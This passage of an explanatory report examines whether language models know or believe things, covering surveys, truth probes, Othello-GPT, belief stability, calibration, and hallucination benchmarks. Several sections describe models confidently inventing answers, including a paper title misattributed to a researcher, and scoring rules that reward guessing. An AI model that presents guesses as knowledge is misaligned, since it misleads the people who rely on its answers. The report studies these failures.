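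There doesn't seem to be a later survey that asks experts whether models *know* things. The closest is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), which asked researchers whether systems based on language models are intelligent. About 71% said that current systems are not, and about 60% said the same of future systems built on similar technology. The share who strongly disagreed that the systems are intelligent fell from 31% for current systems to 16% for future ones, so many were less sure about future systems even if they still disagreed. These results may not apply to knowledge, since a person can know a lot without being especially intelligent.

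Ordinary speakers may follow none of the five definitions. In *Justified True Belief revisited*, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues gave 1,295 Americans short descriptions of a man called Steve and asked whether he knew something, such as that an invented astronomical phenomenon exists. The descriptions varied in how sure Steve was, whether he was right and how good his grounds were. Making him unsure reduced the share who said he knew by about 42 percentage points. Making him right raised it by about 18 points, and better grounds raised it by five at most. When Steve was confident of something false, more than half the participants still said he knew it. The study wasn't about AI, but if people judge chatbots in the same way, a confident chatbot will seem to know things whether or not it is right. That is a reason to be careful with Cappelen and Dever's argument that we can simply see that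 models answer our questions and infer from this what they know.

People may also judge knowledge by a different standard from the one they state. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* (2025) reports a study of whether people in 17 populations across 11 countries demand more evidence for knowledge when a mistake would have serious consequences. They did when asked how much evidence someone should collect, but not when asked whether someone with a fixed amount of evidence knows. The paper concludes that people's beliefs about when to ascribe knowledge differ from how they ascribe it in practice. A philosopher who selects "justified true belief" in a survey might therefore use a different standard when talking to a chatbot.

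### What people still disagree about

If everyone agreed to use predictive accuracy, one of the five definitions, most of the dispute could be settled by counting correct answers. People would first have to agree on which consequences to test and how many mistakes to allow, but then a sceptic and an enthusiast should get the same result from the same model. They might still disagree about whether its answers express beliefs, but this would make little difference to the result if the test counts the answers either way.

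Agreeing on justified true belief would settle much less, because people disagree about what justifies a belief. In the PhilPapers survey, 51% of philosophers leaned towards externalism about justification, the family of views that includes reliabilism, and 36% leaned towards internalism, which ties justification to the believer's own perspective. An externalist could count Llama's belief about platypuses as justified because it is usually right about animals, even if it couldn't say why. An internalist would want to know whether the model had reasons for the belief, and whether the reasons it gave were really its own.

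Under the virtue definition, whether a model knows something depends partly on what happens inside it, which experiments can help to establish. If researchers found that Llama's answers about animals came from a dependable store of facts, people who accept this definition should become more willing to say that it knows those facts. If knowledge is treated as primitive, it isn't clear what evidence would count, so agreeing on that definition would do little to settle the argument. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, ask whether models have justified true belief and, if they don't, whether some other form of knowledge suits them better. A new form would help only if its conditions were easier to check than those for justified true belief.

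The question of belief complicates every definition except perhaps the one that treats knowledge as primitive. A person who thinks that a chatbot's answers never express beliefs will say that it knows nothing, however true, well justified or consistent the answers are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) surveys several competing theories of what it takes to represent the world, so even if philosophers agreed on what "know" means, they would still disagree about "believe". Millière and Buckner trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about language and cognition, and the dispute about belief fits that pattern. But researchers can test part of the question about belief by measuring how stable a model's answers are.

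## Whether models hold stable beliefs

If a friend says the pharmacy closes at six, sets off at half past five and gives the same time to anyone who asks, we conclude that she believes it. We have less behavioral evidence about what a language model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that we can offer people bets to find out how likely they think something is, but a model can't receive the money and might not care about it. However, researchers can read and change any number inside an open model and restart a conversation from exactly the same state, which they can't do with a person. Much of the research on belief therefore looks for a state inside the model that functions as a belief.

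### Carrying information and using it

According to Millière and Buckner, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses that information.

Researchers test for information with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read something from a model's internal activations. They give the model statements they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and record the activations at one layer of the network as a list of numbers, *h*. They then adjust a list of weights, *w*, until

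P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*w*·*h*))

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones, and try the probe on statements it hasn't seen. The weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

A successful probe might have created the pattern instead of finding it in the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, with random numbers. They scored each probe by how often it rates a true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the random network and 1 on the trained one.

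A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes to match. In one experiment, erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at subject-verb agreement. Millière and Buckner add a check for errors, because beliefs can be false. If a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, a probe should read "plural" from its activations, and changing them to encode "singular" should correct the verb.

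### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known network to pass both tests is Othello-GPT, the small model that learned to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the other player's discs that they trap. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* explains that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million sequences of moves, written as tokens such as "E3, D3, C5". The data included no description of a board, colours or players.

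They then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, while more powerful ones were about 98% accurate. Mitchell objected that a powerful probe could have worked out the position itself from a stored list of moves. Neel Nanda and colleagues then trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of the colours, and accuracy rose to 99.5%, because the network represented discs relative to the player whose turn it was. When they edited the activations to switch a disc from one player to the other, the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

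In 2024, a group of students reported that the Othello network computes the board position from many local rules. One rule says, roughly, that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are now "yours". Another says that B4 is empty if it doesn't come before A4 in the list of moves. Some rules are wrong in some positions and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. Mitchell thinks these rules are too specific to count as an abstract model of the game and would not work on a ten-by-ten board.

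The students' finding is stronger evidence against the claim that Othello-GPT understands the game than against the claim that it represents the current position. People also form beliefs by rules of thumb, and these still count as beliefs. But a system that relies on thousands of local rules may go wrong in unusual cases where a general method wouldn't. Millière and Buckner also note that there is no evidence that the network tries out future moves on its internal board, as a player planning ahead would.

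### Four conditions for a belief

A record of a board position is a long way from a belief that Paris is in France. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a state inside a model is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the state should mostly mark true statements as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: if the state marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should treat two wordings of the same claim alike.
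- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it decides what to write.

Accuracy should be expected only on questions the model is in a position to get right. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. Accuracy is also not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because on any practical set of test statements, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to confirm online, and the probe could be detecting one of those instead.

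In their example of use, a model advises someone on whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. If researchers shift the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should stop recommending the umbrella. This test is generally harder to run than the one on grammar, because what a believer does also depends on its aims. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, but the two say different things.

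Uniformity seems the least essential of the four. A model that recorded truths about cities in one way and truths about numbers in another would be harder to interpret, but it isn't obvious that it would believe any less. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less accept this. They call the condition pragmatic and allow that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense.

### Probes and the word "not"

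The same two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, had already shown that a probe can easily mislead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), they trained probes of an existing design on LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta. The probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of a set of true and false scientific statements. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than chance. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

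A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, since it would misclassify the negation of every sentence it had classified correctly. These probes scored somewhat higher, but they clearly weren't detecting whether the model took the whole sentence to be true.

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure came from the models, not the probes. They trained probes on positive statements about six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the post-trained version of that model. These results are encouraging, but a probe only had to do better than chance to count as successful.

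Some of the failures may also come from probing the wrong layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of the post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" got nearly all the negated ones backwards. Probes in the middle layers handled them well. Bao and colleagues had probed the smaller models at layer 12 or 13, and Poulis and colleagues found that by layer 12 Llama-3.1-8B had only partly separated truth from the presence of "not". So the trend with capability could partly reflect which layers the researchers chose. Probing too early can't explain the original failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last few of 60 layers.

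Newer probes have largely overcome the problem with "not" in some models, at least for simple facts. They do less well when the model has to work something out. Poulis and colleagues tested sums with up to three operations and statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. The probes could not read truth until later layers, and the directions they found there were less stable from one layer to the next.

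Most probes have another weakness: they classify every statement as true or false, whereas a person who has never heard of a place can decline to judge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, built a probe with a third option, "neither", and tested it on 16 models. Some of the statements were about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They found a separate signal for such statements, and the signals for truth and falsehood were not simply opposites. This makes the comparison with belief more plausible, since suspending judgement is different from being torn between two answers.

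### What a conversation can change

Even a good probe may give a different reading later in the same conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 using basic factual questions paired with right and wrong answers. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. After that, the probe rated wrong answers as more factual than right ones. It had apparently been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give.

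They therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to find something that stayed the same across both. Then they fed the model a scripted conversation in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the new probe too was rating false answers on those subjects as more factual than true ones. But its readings for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, changed little. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

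Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model is playing a role that the conversation has set up. If so, the probe may be measuring what counts as true for the character. An actor who plays a god still believes that he is human, but it is unclear whether the model has beliefs of its own about the subject of the conversation. The probe's readings on general science stay steady, which suggests that the model has something stable on that subject, so the claim that models have no stable beliefs looks too broad. A claim about particular subjects and conversations would be easier to defend.

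### Right answers that never come out

A model might also carry a right answer that it hardly ever gives. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure this. For each question they took a set of plausible answers and paired every correct one with every incorrect one. Their measure of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score:

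K = (1/|Ω|) Σ 1[S(*q*, *a*) > S(*q*, *ã*)]

Here Ω is the set of answer pairs, each with a correct answer *a* and an incorrect answer *ã*, and S is a method for scoring answers to question *q*. The bracket equals 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise. S is based on the probabilities the model gives to words when measuring knowledge on the outside, and comes from a probe when measuring knowledge on the inside.

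In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
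| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1.

Gekhman and colleagues asked three models with seven to nine billion weights about 1,700 questions, drawing 1,000 answers to each question. K was higher when measured from the models' internal states, for every model and every type of question. The average relative increase was 40%, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which did fairly well when asked to judge whether a given answer was true. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every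 wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of your tongue. Radford's Albert is the reverse case, since he gave the right date but thought he was guessing. But the results are better evidence of information than of belief. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, which doesn't suggest certainty, and K would be 1 even if all the scores were low, as long as they were in the right order. The model also didn't use the information when it answered "BMW", so on that question the state seems to fail the test of use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. And since each question had a single wording, the study didn't test whether the hidden answer would persist if the question were rephrased.

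### Facts that work in one direction

Older models had trouble naming a celebrity from a parent, a failure known as the "reversal curse". In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents correctly, but only 33% of the same questions in reverse. For example, it could say that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not who her son was.

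Someone who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother also believes that he is her son. If a model gives only one of these answers, that is evidence against its having a single belief behind both. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people also recall things more easily in one direction (few can recite the alphabet backwards). In 2024, researchers at Meta trained models on text in both normal and reversed order, with names kept intact, and these models did much better at reversing facts. This training is a practical remedy, but its success is consistent with a model storing each direction separately. The figures for GPT-4 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

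### How well a belief holds up

More recent work tries to measure stability for one belief at a time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a stable belief should survive being considered alongside anything else the believer hasn't ruled out. Suppose a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as

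γ(*P*) = (number of statements *x* for which P(*P* | *x*) > *t*) / (number of statements *x*)

where *x* ranges over the other statements that the model doesn't disbelieve, and *t* is the model's threshold for belief. If *P* stays above the threshold given nine out of ten such statements, its stability is 0.9. To estimate P(*P* | *x*), they gave the model sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and applied the three-way probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had developed.

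In tests of 12 models with between 3 and 72 billion weights, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. A model's confidence in a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability, so stability isn't just a measure of confidence.

The figure for drugs is lower than it may sound, because most of the other statements were about different drugs, and learning what one drug treats should rarely change anyone's mind about another. On average, more than a quarter of the other statements still pushed a belief below the threshold, which could be as low as one third. Either these beliefs are fragile or the probe reacts to irrelevant features of the longer sentence.

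Dies and colleagues also tested whether the stability measure predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, then had a simulated user disagree three times. The less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The typical difference was only one to three percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 of the 36. The measure therefore predicts behaviour, but only weakly so far. High stability isn't always good, since a false belief that no evidence could shift would score very well.

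### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that a speaker who states something presents herself as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 language models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, recognise this absurdity. They built sentences from 200 simple claims and asked the models whether each one made sense. In a typical sentence, someone called Robin says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."

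Models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, which is how people rank them too. Rewording the sentences didn't make models more likely to accept them. But when Robin read the first half from a worksheet and then added her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points among models that reasoned in writing first and by 40 among those that didn't. For ordinary sentences, the same change added only 6 and 15 points respectively. The models evidently responded to whether Robin was vouching for what she said.

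Zheng and colleagues then asked each model what Robin would say in 12 situations and, separately, which situation she might be in if she said the paradoxical sentence. The two sets of answers often didn't match. When models wrote out their reasoning, they judged the sentence possible in 27% to 58% of the situations where they had earlier rated it as something Robin wouldn't say. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that they were applying a rule they had learned about such sentences, not working out what Robin must believe.

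This is evidence about how models interpret speakers, but we can learn little from it about whether models have beliefs, because all the questions were about Robin. A model could judge every case correctly without having any beliefs, and many people who have beliefs would struggle to explain what is wrong with Moore's sentence. A more relevant experiment would look for the paradox in the model itself, by checking whether it sincerely states things that a good probe indicates it doesn't believe.

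### What would settle the matter

No single experiment will settle whether models hold stable beliefs, but it is fairly clear what strong evidence would look like. Researchers would find a state in a current model that marks statements as true or false, and a probe could read that state across negations, rewordings and subjects the probe wasn't trained on. Changing the state for one fact would change both the model's answers and its actions. For example, an agent whose state no longer marked "Oslo is in Norway" as true would stop booking flights to Norway for a meeting in Oslo. The state would change when the model got good evidence, but not when a user merely insisted. So far, researchers have found parts of this evidence in different models, mostly small ones, and often for simple facts such as a city's location.

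The result would be negative if researchers searched thoroughly and found no such state, or if they found that models' answers change so much with wording and pressure that no belief explains them.

If researchers failed to find the state, it would matter most to people who think belief requires an internal representation. Herrmann and Levinstein say they would then see little use in attributing beliefs to models, and Chalmers's proposed log of a system's attitudes would contain much less. Cappelen and Dever could keep their position because their argument doesn't depend on the mechanism, and interpretationists could keep theirs. Budding's account of tacit knowledge would also be unaffected, since it requires a shared component for each fact, not a general marker of truth.

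Unstable answers would be harder for Cappelen and Dever to accept, because the case for attributing beliefs to models rests on those attributions helping us predict behaviour. A model would have instrumental knowledge, in Paul's sense, only on questions that it answers reliably however they are worded.

People who think models know nothing could accept either result without changing their minds. Goddu and colleagues could also accept a positive result, since they would still call the model a tool. Evidence could matter more to Shanahan's view, especially evidence that a system revises its claims. Those who think only capability matters would still care about unstable answers, but as a fault in performance. A forecaster could likewise account for the instability without deciding whether to call whatever underlies the answers a belief.

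## Whether models can tell what they know from what they do not

Suppose a pharmacist gives the right dose of every medicine she has studied and, in the same tone, makes up a dose for every medicine she hasn't. Her answers could be stable, since she might remember what she made up. But nobody could safely act on one without checking it, and most accounts of justification would count this against her. An internalist would object that a guess seems no different to her from a memory. A reliabilist would look at how often her answers are right, and if she has studied only half the medicines, that rate will be low.

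The reliabilist could instead treat remembering and guessing as two processes, each with its own success rate. Her answers would then be justified when she remembers the dose, even though neither she nor her customers could tell which answers those were. We can ask whether anything inside a language model separates recalling from guessing, and whether its answers reflect the difference.

### Confidence that matches success

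A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with 90% confidence in 50 of its answers and 60% confidence in the other 50. If it is calibrated, about 45 of the first group and 30 of the second will be right. If only 35 of the first group are right, it is overconfident there by 20 percentage points. Researchers often sum this up as the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

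ECE = Σ*ᵍ* (*nᵍ*/*N*) × |accuracy*ᵍ* − confidence*ᵍ*|

Here *nᵍ* is the number of answers in group *g*, and *N* is the total. The overconfident model has an error of 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

Calibration alone doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows. A model could get 75 of 100 questions right and be 75% confident in every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help us find the 25 wrong answers. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is chance).

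In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early language models, including GPT-2, and found that the probabilities they gave to answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, got much better results at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion weights. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and compared the probability the models gave each letter with how often it was correct. The largest model was well calibrated, and calibration generally improved with size.

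The multiple-choice format made this easier. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply. A model can choose well among listed answers by comparing them, but to use "none of the above" it must judge whether each one is correct. Post-training also seemed to leave models poorly calibrated, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely restored calibration on three tests.

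### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath and colleagues then had a model answer questions freely and judge whether each of its answers was true or false. The model found this harder than judging answers written by people, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own answers as plausible. It did better when it was shown five of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them. When the prompt also included worked examples, the answers that the largest model rated as more likely true than false were correct far more often than its answers overall.

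A harder test is whether a model can predict its success from the question alone. The researchers drew 30 answers from the model to each of a large set of trivia questions and counted how many were right. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that proportion before answering. On new trivia questions, its discrimination score was 0.86. With no further training, it scored 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on guessing the last word of a passage. On the new kinds of task, its confidence was often far from its actual success rate, and usually too low.

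The model might only have learned which questions are hard for everyone. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which is modest evidence that a model can learn something about itself. Even so, success isn't always a sign of knowledge. A model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about three-quarters of the time if it picked at random, an example they credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

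### How a familiar name switches off a refusal

Kadavath and colleagues had to train their model to predict its own success, but models also develop a cruder signal of what they know without such training. In 2024, Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of "features", many of which respond to something recognisable. Some features responded to names that the model could state facts about, and others to names that it couldn't. The same features distinguished known from unknown names of sports players, films, cities and songs.

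They then found that strengthening the feature for familiar names made the chatbot version of Gemma invent facts about things that didn't exist, while strengthening the one for unfamiliar names made it decline questions it could normally answer. They had found both features in the base model, which suggests that post-training produced refusals by using a distinction the base model already made.

Researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. It works roughly like this:

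1. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features, which suppress the ones that lead to declining.
3. The model goes on to answer that he plays basketball.

When researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it declined to answer because nothing suppressed its default of declining. When they artificially activated the features that represent known entities, Claude answered that Batkin played chess.

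The same thing can happen without interference. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, but the model couldn't recall any of his papers, so it produced a plausible title. A familiar name is only a rough sign that the model has the particular fact someone wants.

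People, too, can mistake familiarity with a question for knowledge of its answer. In 1992, the psychologists Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people practise arithmetic problems and then decide very quickly whether they could recall an answer or would have to work it out. People were more likely to think they could recall the answer if they had often seen the numbers in the problem, even when the operation had changed and the problem was new.

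These experiments count against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' claim that a model reports no internal signal when it writes that it is unsure. At least some models have such a signal, and changing it changes whether they decline to answer. They also give the generous reliabilist some support, because Claude processes a question about Jordan differently from one about a name it doesn't recognize. But the experiments don't show how often the signal is right, and the models tested are now old.

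### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of whether models recognize what they don't know, for Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. Models get no web search or other tools, and their instructions say that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer.

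Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a sample question about the energy content of a ton of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units, the correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Another question is who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment about knowledge. If a model replies that it isn't aware who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

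The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave an incorrect answer:

Hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate doesn't measure how many of a model's answers are wrong. A student who attempts all 100 questions in an exam and gets 99 right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because she guessed on the only question she missed.

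Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for a revised test, listed a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at the start of November 2026, the lowest of any model, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Later that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was nevertheless second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy. Some leading models guess even more. The test also gives a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, and from the published figures we can work out roughly how two models divided their answers:

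| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Incorrect | 22 | 5 |
| Declined or partially correct | 10 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Correct, as a share of correct and incorrect answers | 76% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers, but a definite answer from Carbon is more likely to be right, so which model knows more depends on what we mean by knowledge. If knowledge is just true belief, and the models' answers express beliefs, Fable 5.1 probably knows more. If knowledge also requires a reliable source, as it does for Paul and for reliabilists, any given definite answer from Carbon has a better claim to count as knowledge.

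A model's hallucination rate can rise because the model has learned something. A model that misses 40 questions, answering 20 wrongly and declining 20, has a rate of 50%. If it then learns ten of the answers it had declined to give, it misses only 30 questions but still answers 20 wrongly, so its rate rises to 67%. A very low rate isn't proof of knowledge either, because a program that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

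"Guess" may also be the wrong word for some of the incorrect answers. A model that learned a mistake from its training text and repeats it every time has something more like a false belief. Models answer each question only once in the test, so the results can't distinguish false beliefs from made-up answers.

How developers train a model seems to affect how often it guesses. On the original test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% comes from a revised test, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns against comparing scores across the two versions, so the higher rate doesn't mean that the model has got worse.

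Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that larger models were more accurate but didn't consistently guess less. The model with the best net score also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business. Any judgment about whether a model knows things should therefore at least specify the subject.

### Why tests can reward guessing

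In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues blame much of models' hallucination on how people score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model doesn't know somebody's birthday. If it names a day at random, it has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, and if it says it doesn't know, it has none. Training models to do well on such tests therefore tends to produce models that guess.

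More generally, suppose a wrong answer costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right. The expected score for answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is better than the zero points for declining only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, any chance at all is worth taking. The AA-Omniscience net score takes off one point for a wrong answer, so answering pays only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of nine points would raise that to 90%. Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests state the required confidence in the instructions, so that a model knows when it should decline.

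The scoring rule can change which model looks best. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 guessed on 81% of the questions it missed and Grok 4 on 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, at 36%, but came first on the net score because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so declining every question would have earned fourth place. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers, which would make answering worthwhile whenever a model's chance of being right is above one third.

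This argument explains why developers might produce models that guess, but it doesn't show that the models can't do better. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam may know that she is guessing. Guessing is also sometimes what we want. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, where someone can run the code to see whether it works, but that nobody should make up a fact.

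Kalai and colleagues also think that pretraining would cause some errors however people scored the tests. A network can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from other people's. If the date appeared once or never in the training text, a base model that continues text plausibly will often give the wrong one. The finished model can avoid these errors by declining such questions.

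### Belief and knowledge in other people

A separate question is whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what they know. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE. They collected 500 true statements from ten subject areas and wrote a false version of each. For example, "QR codes were invented in Japan in 1994" became "QR codes were invented in the UK in 1994". They put these 1,000 statements into 13 kinds of question and gave the resulting 13,000 questions to 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

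Some questions have the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not *p* is true. The models answered yes 92.1% of the time when *p* was true, but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. When a user said they believed that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis and asked whether they believed it, GPT-4o replied that this could not be determined. The models did better with other people's false beliefs, answering correctly 80.7% of the time when the believer was "James" or "Mary".

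That last figure is a reason to doubt that the models lacked the concept of a false belief, since they could usually attribute one to James. The first-person question is also strange. If a friend told you she believed QR codes came from the UK and then asked, "Do I believe that?", you might well think she wanted to know whether it was true.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested this explanation in August 2026. They used the same 1,000 statements with ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and replaced "believe" with 18 different expressions. They then subtracted each expression's accuracy on false statements from its accuracy on true ones. A few of the gaps, averaged over the models, were:

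| Expression | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| I vaguely remember that | +50 |
| I am certain that | +49 |
| I believe that | +28 |
| I seriously doubt that | −14 |

We would expect the reversal for "seriously doubt" if models were checking the statement instead of reporting the user's attitude. A model that checks a false statement will reject it, and so will tend to agree that the user doubts it. If the statement is true, the model will tend to say that the user doesn't doubt it, even though the user has just said they do.

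The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample, about 43% of the responses mainly checked whether the statement was true. Those responses were right on 25% of false statements, and the other responses on 76%. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that forbade it. For "believe" and three similar expressions, accuracy on false statements rose from 48% to 81%. An instruction that required checking lowered accuracy to 37%.

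The researchers conclude that the models can report beliefs but often answer a different question from the one the user asked. This seems to explain most of the effect, but even with the instruction, the models were wrong about one time in five on a question that contains its own answer. The researchers didn't test the leading closed models, which may behave differently.

KaBLE also tests whether models recognise that knowledge requires truth. If James knows that Mary knows that *p*, then *p* must be true, but Suzgun and colleagues found that models often failed to make such inferences. Models confirmed true statements somewhat more often when a user had said "I know that *p*" (92.1%) than when simply asked whether the statement was true (85.7%). Suzgun and colleagues worry that this shows too much reliance on wording, but someone's claim to know something is normally some evidence that it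 is true, and a model that ignored this evidence would not fully understand the word "know".

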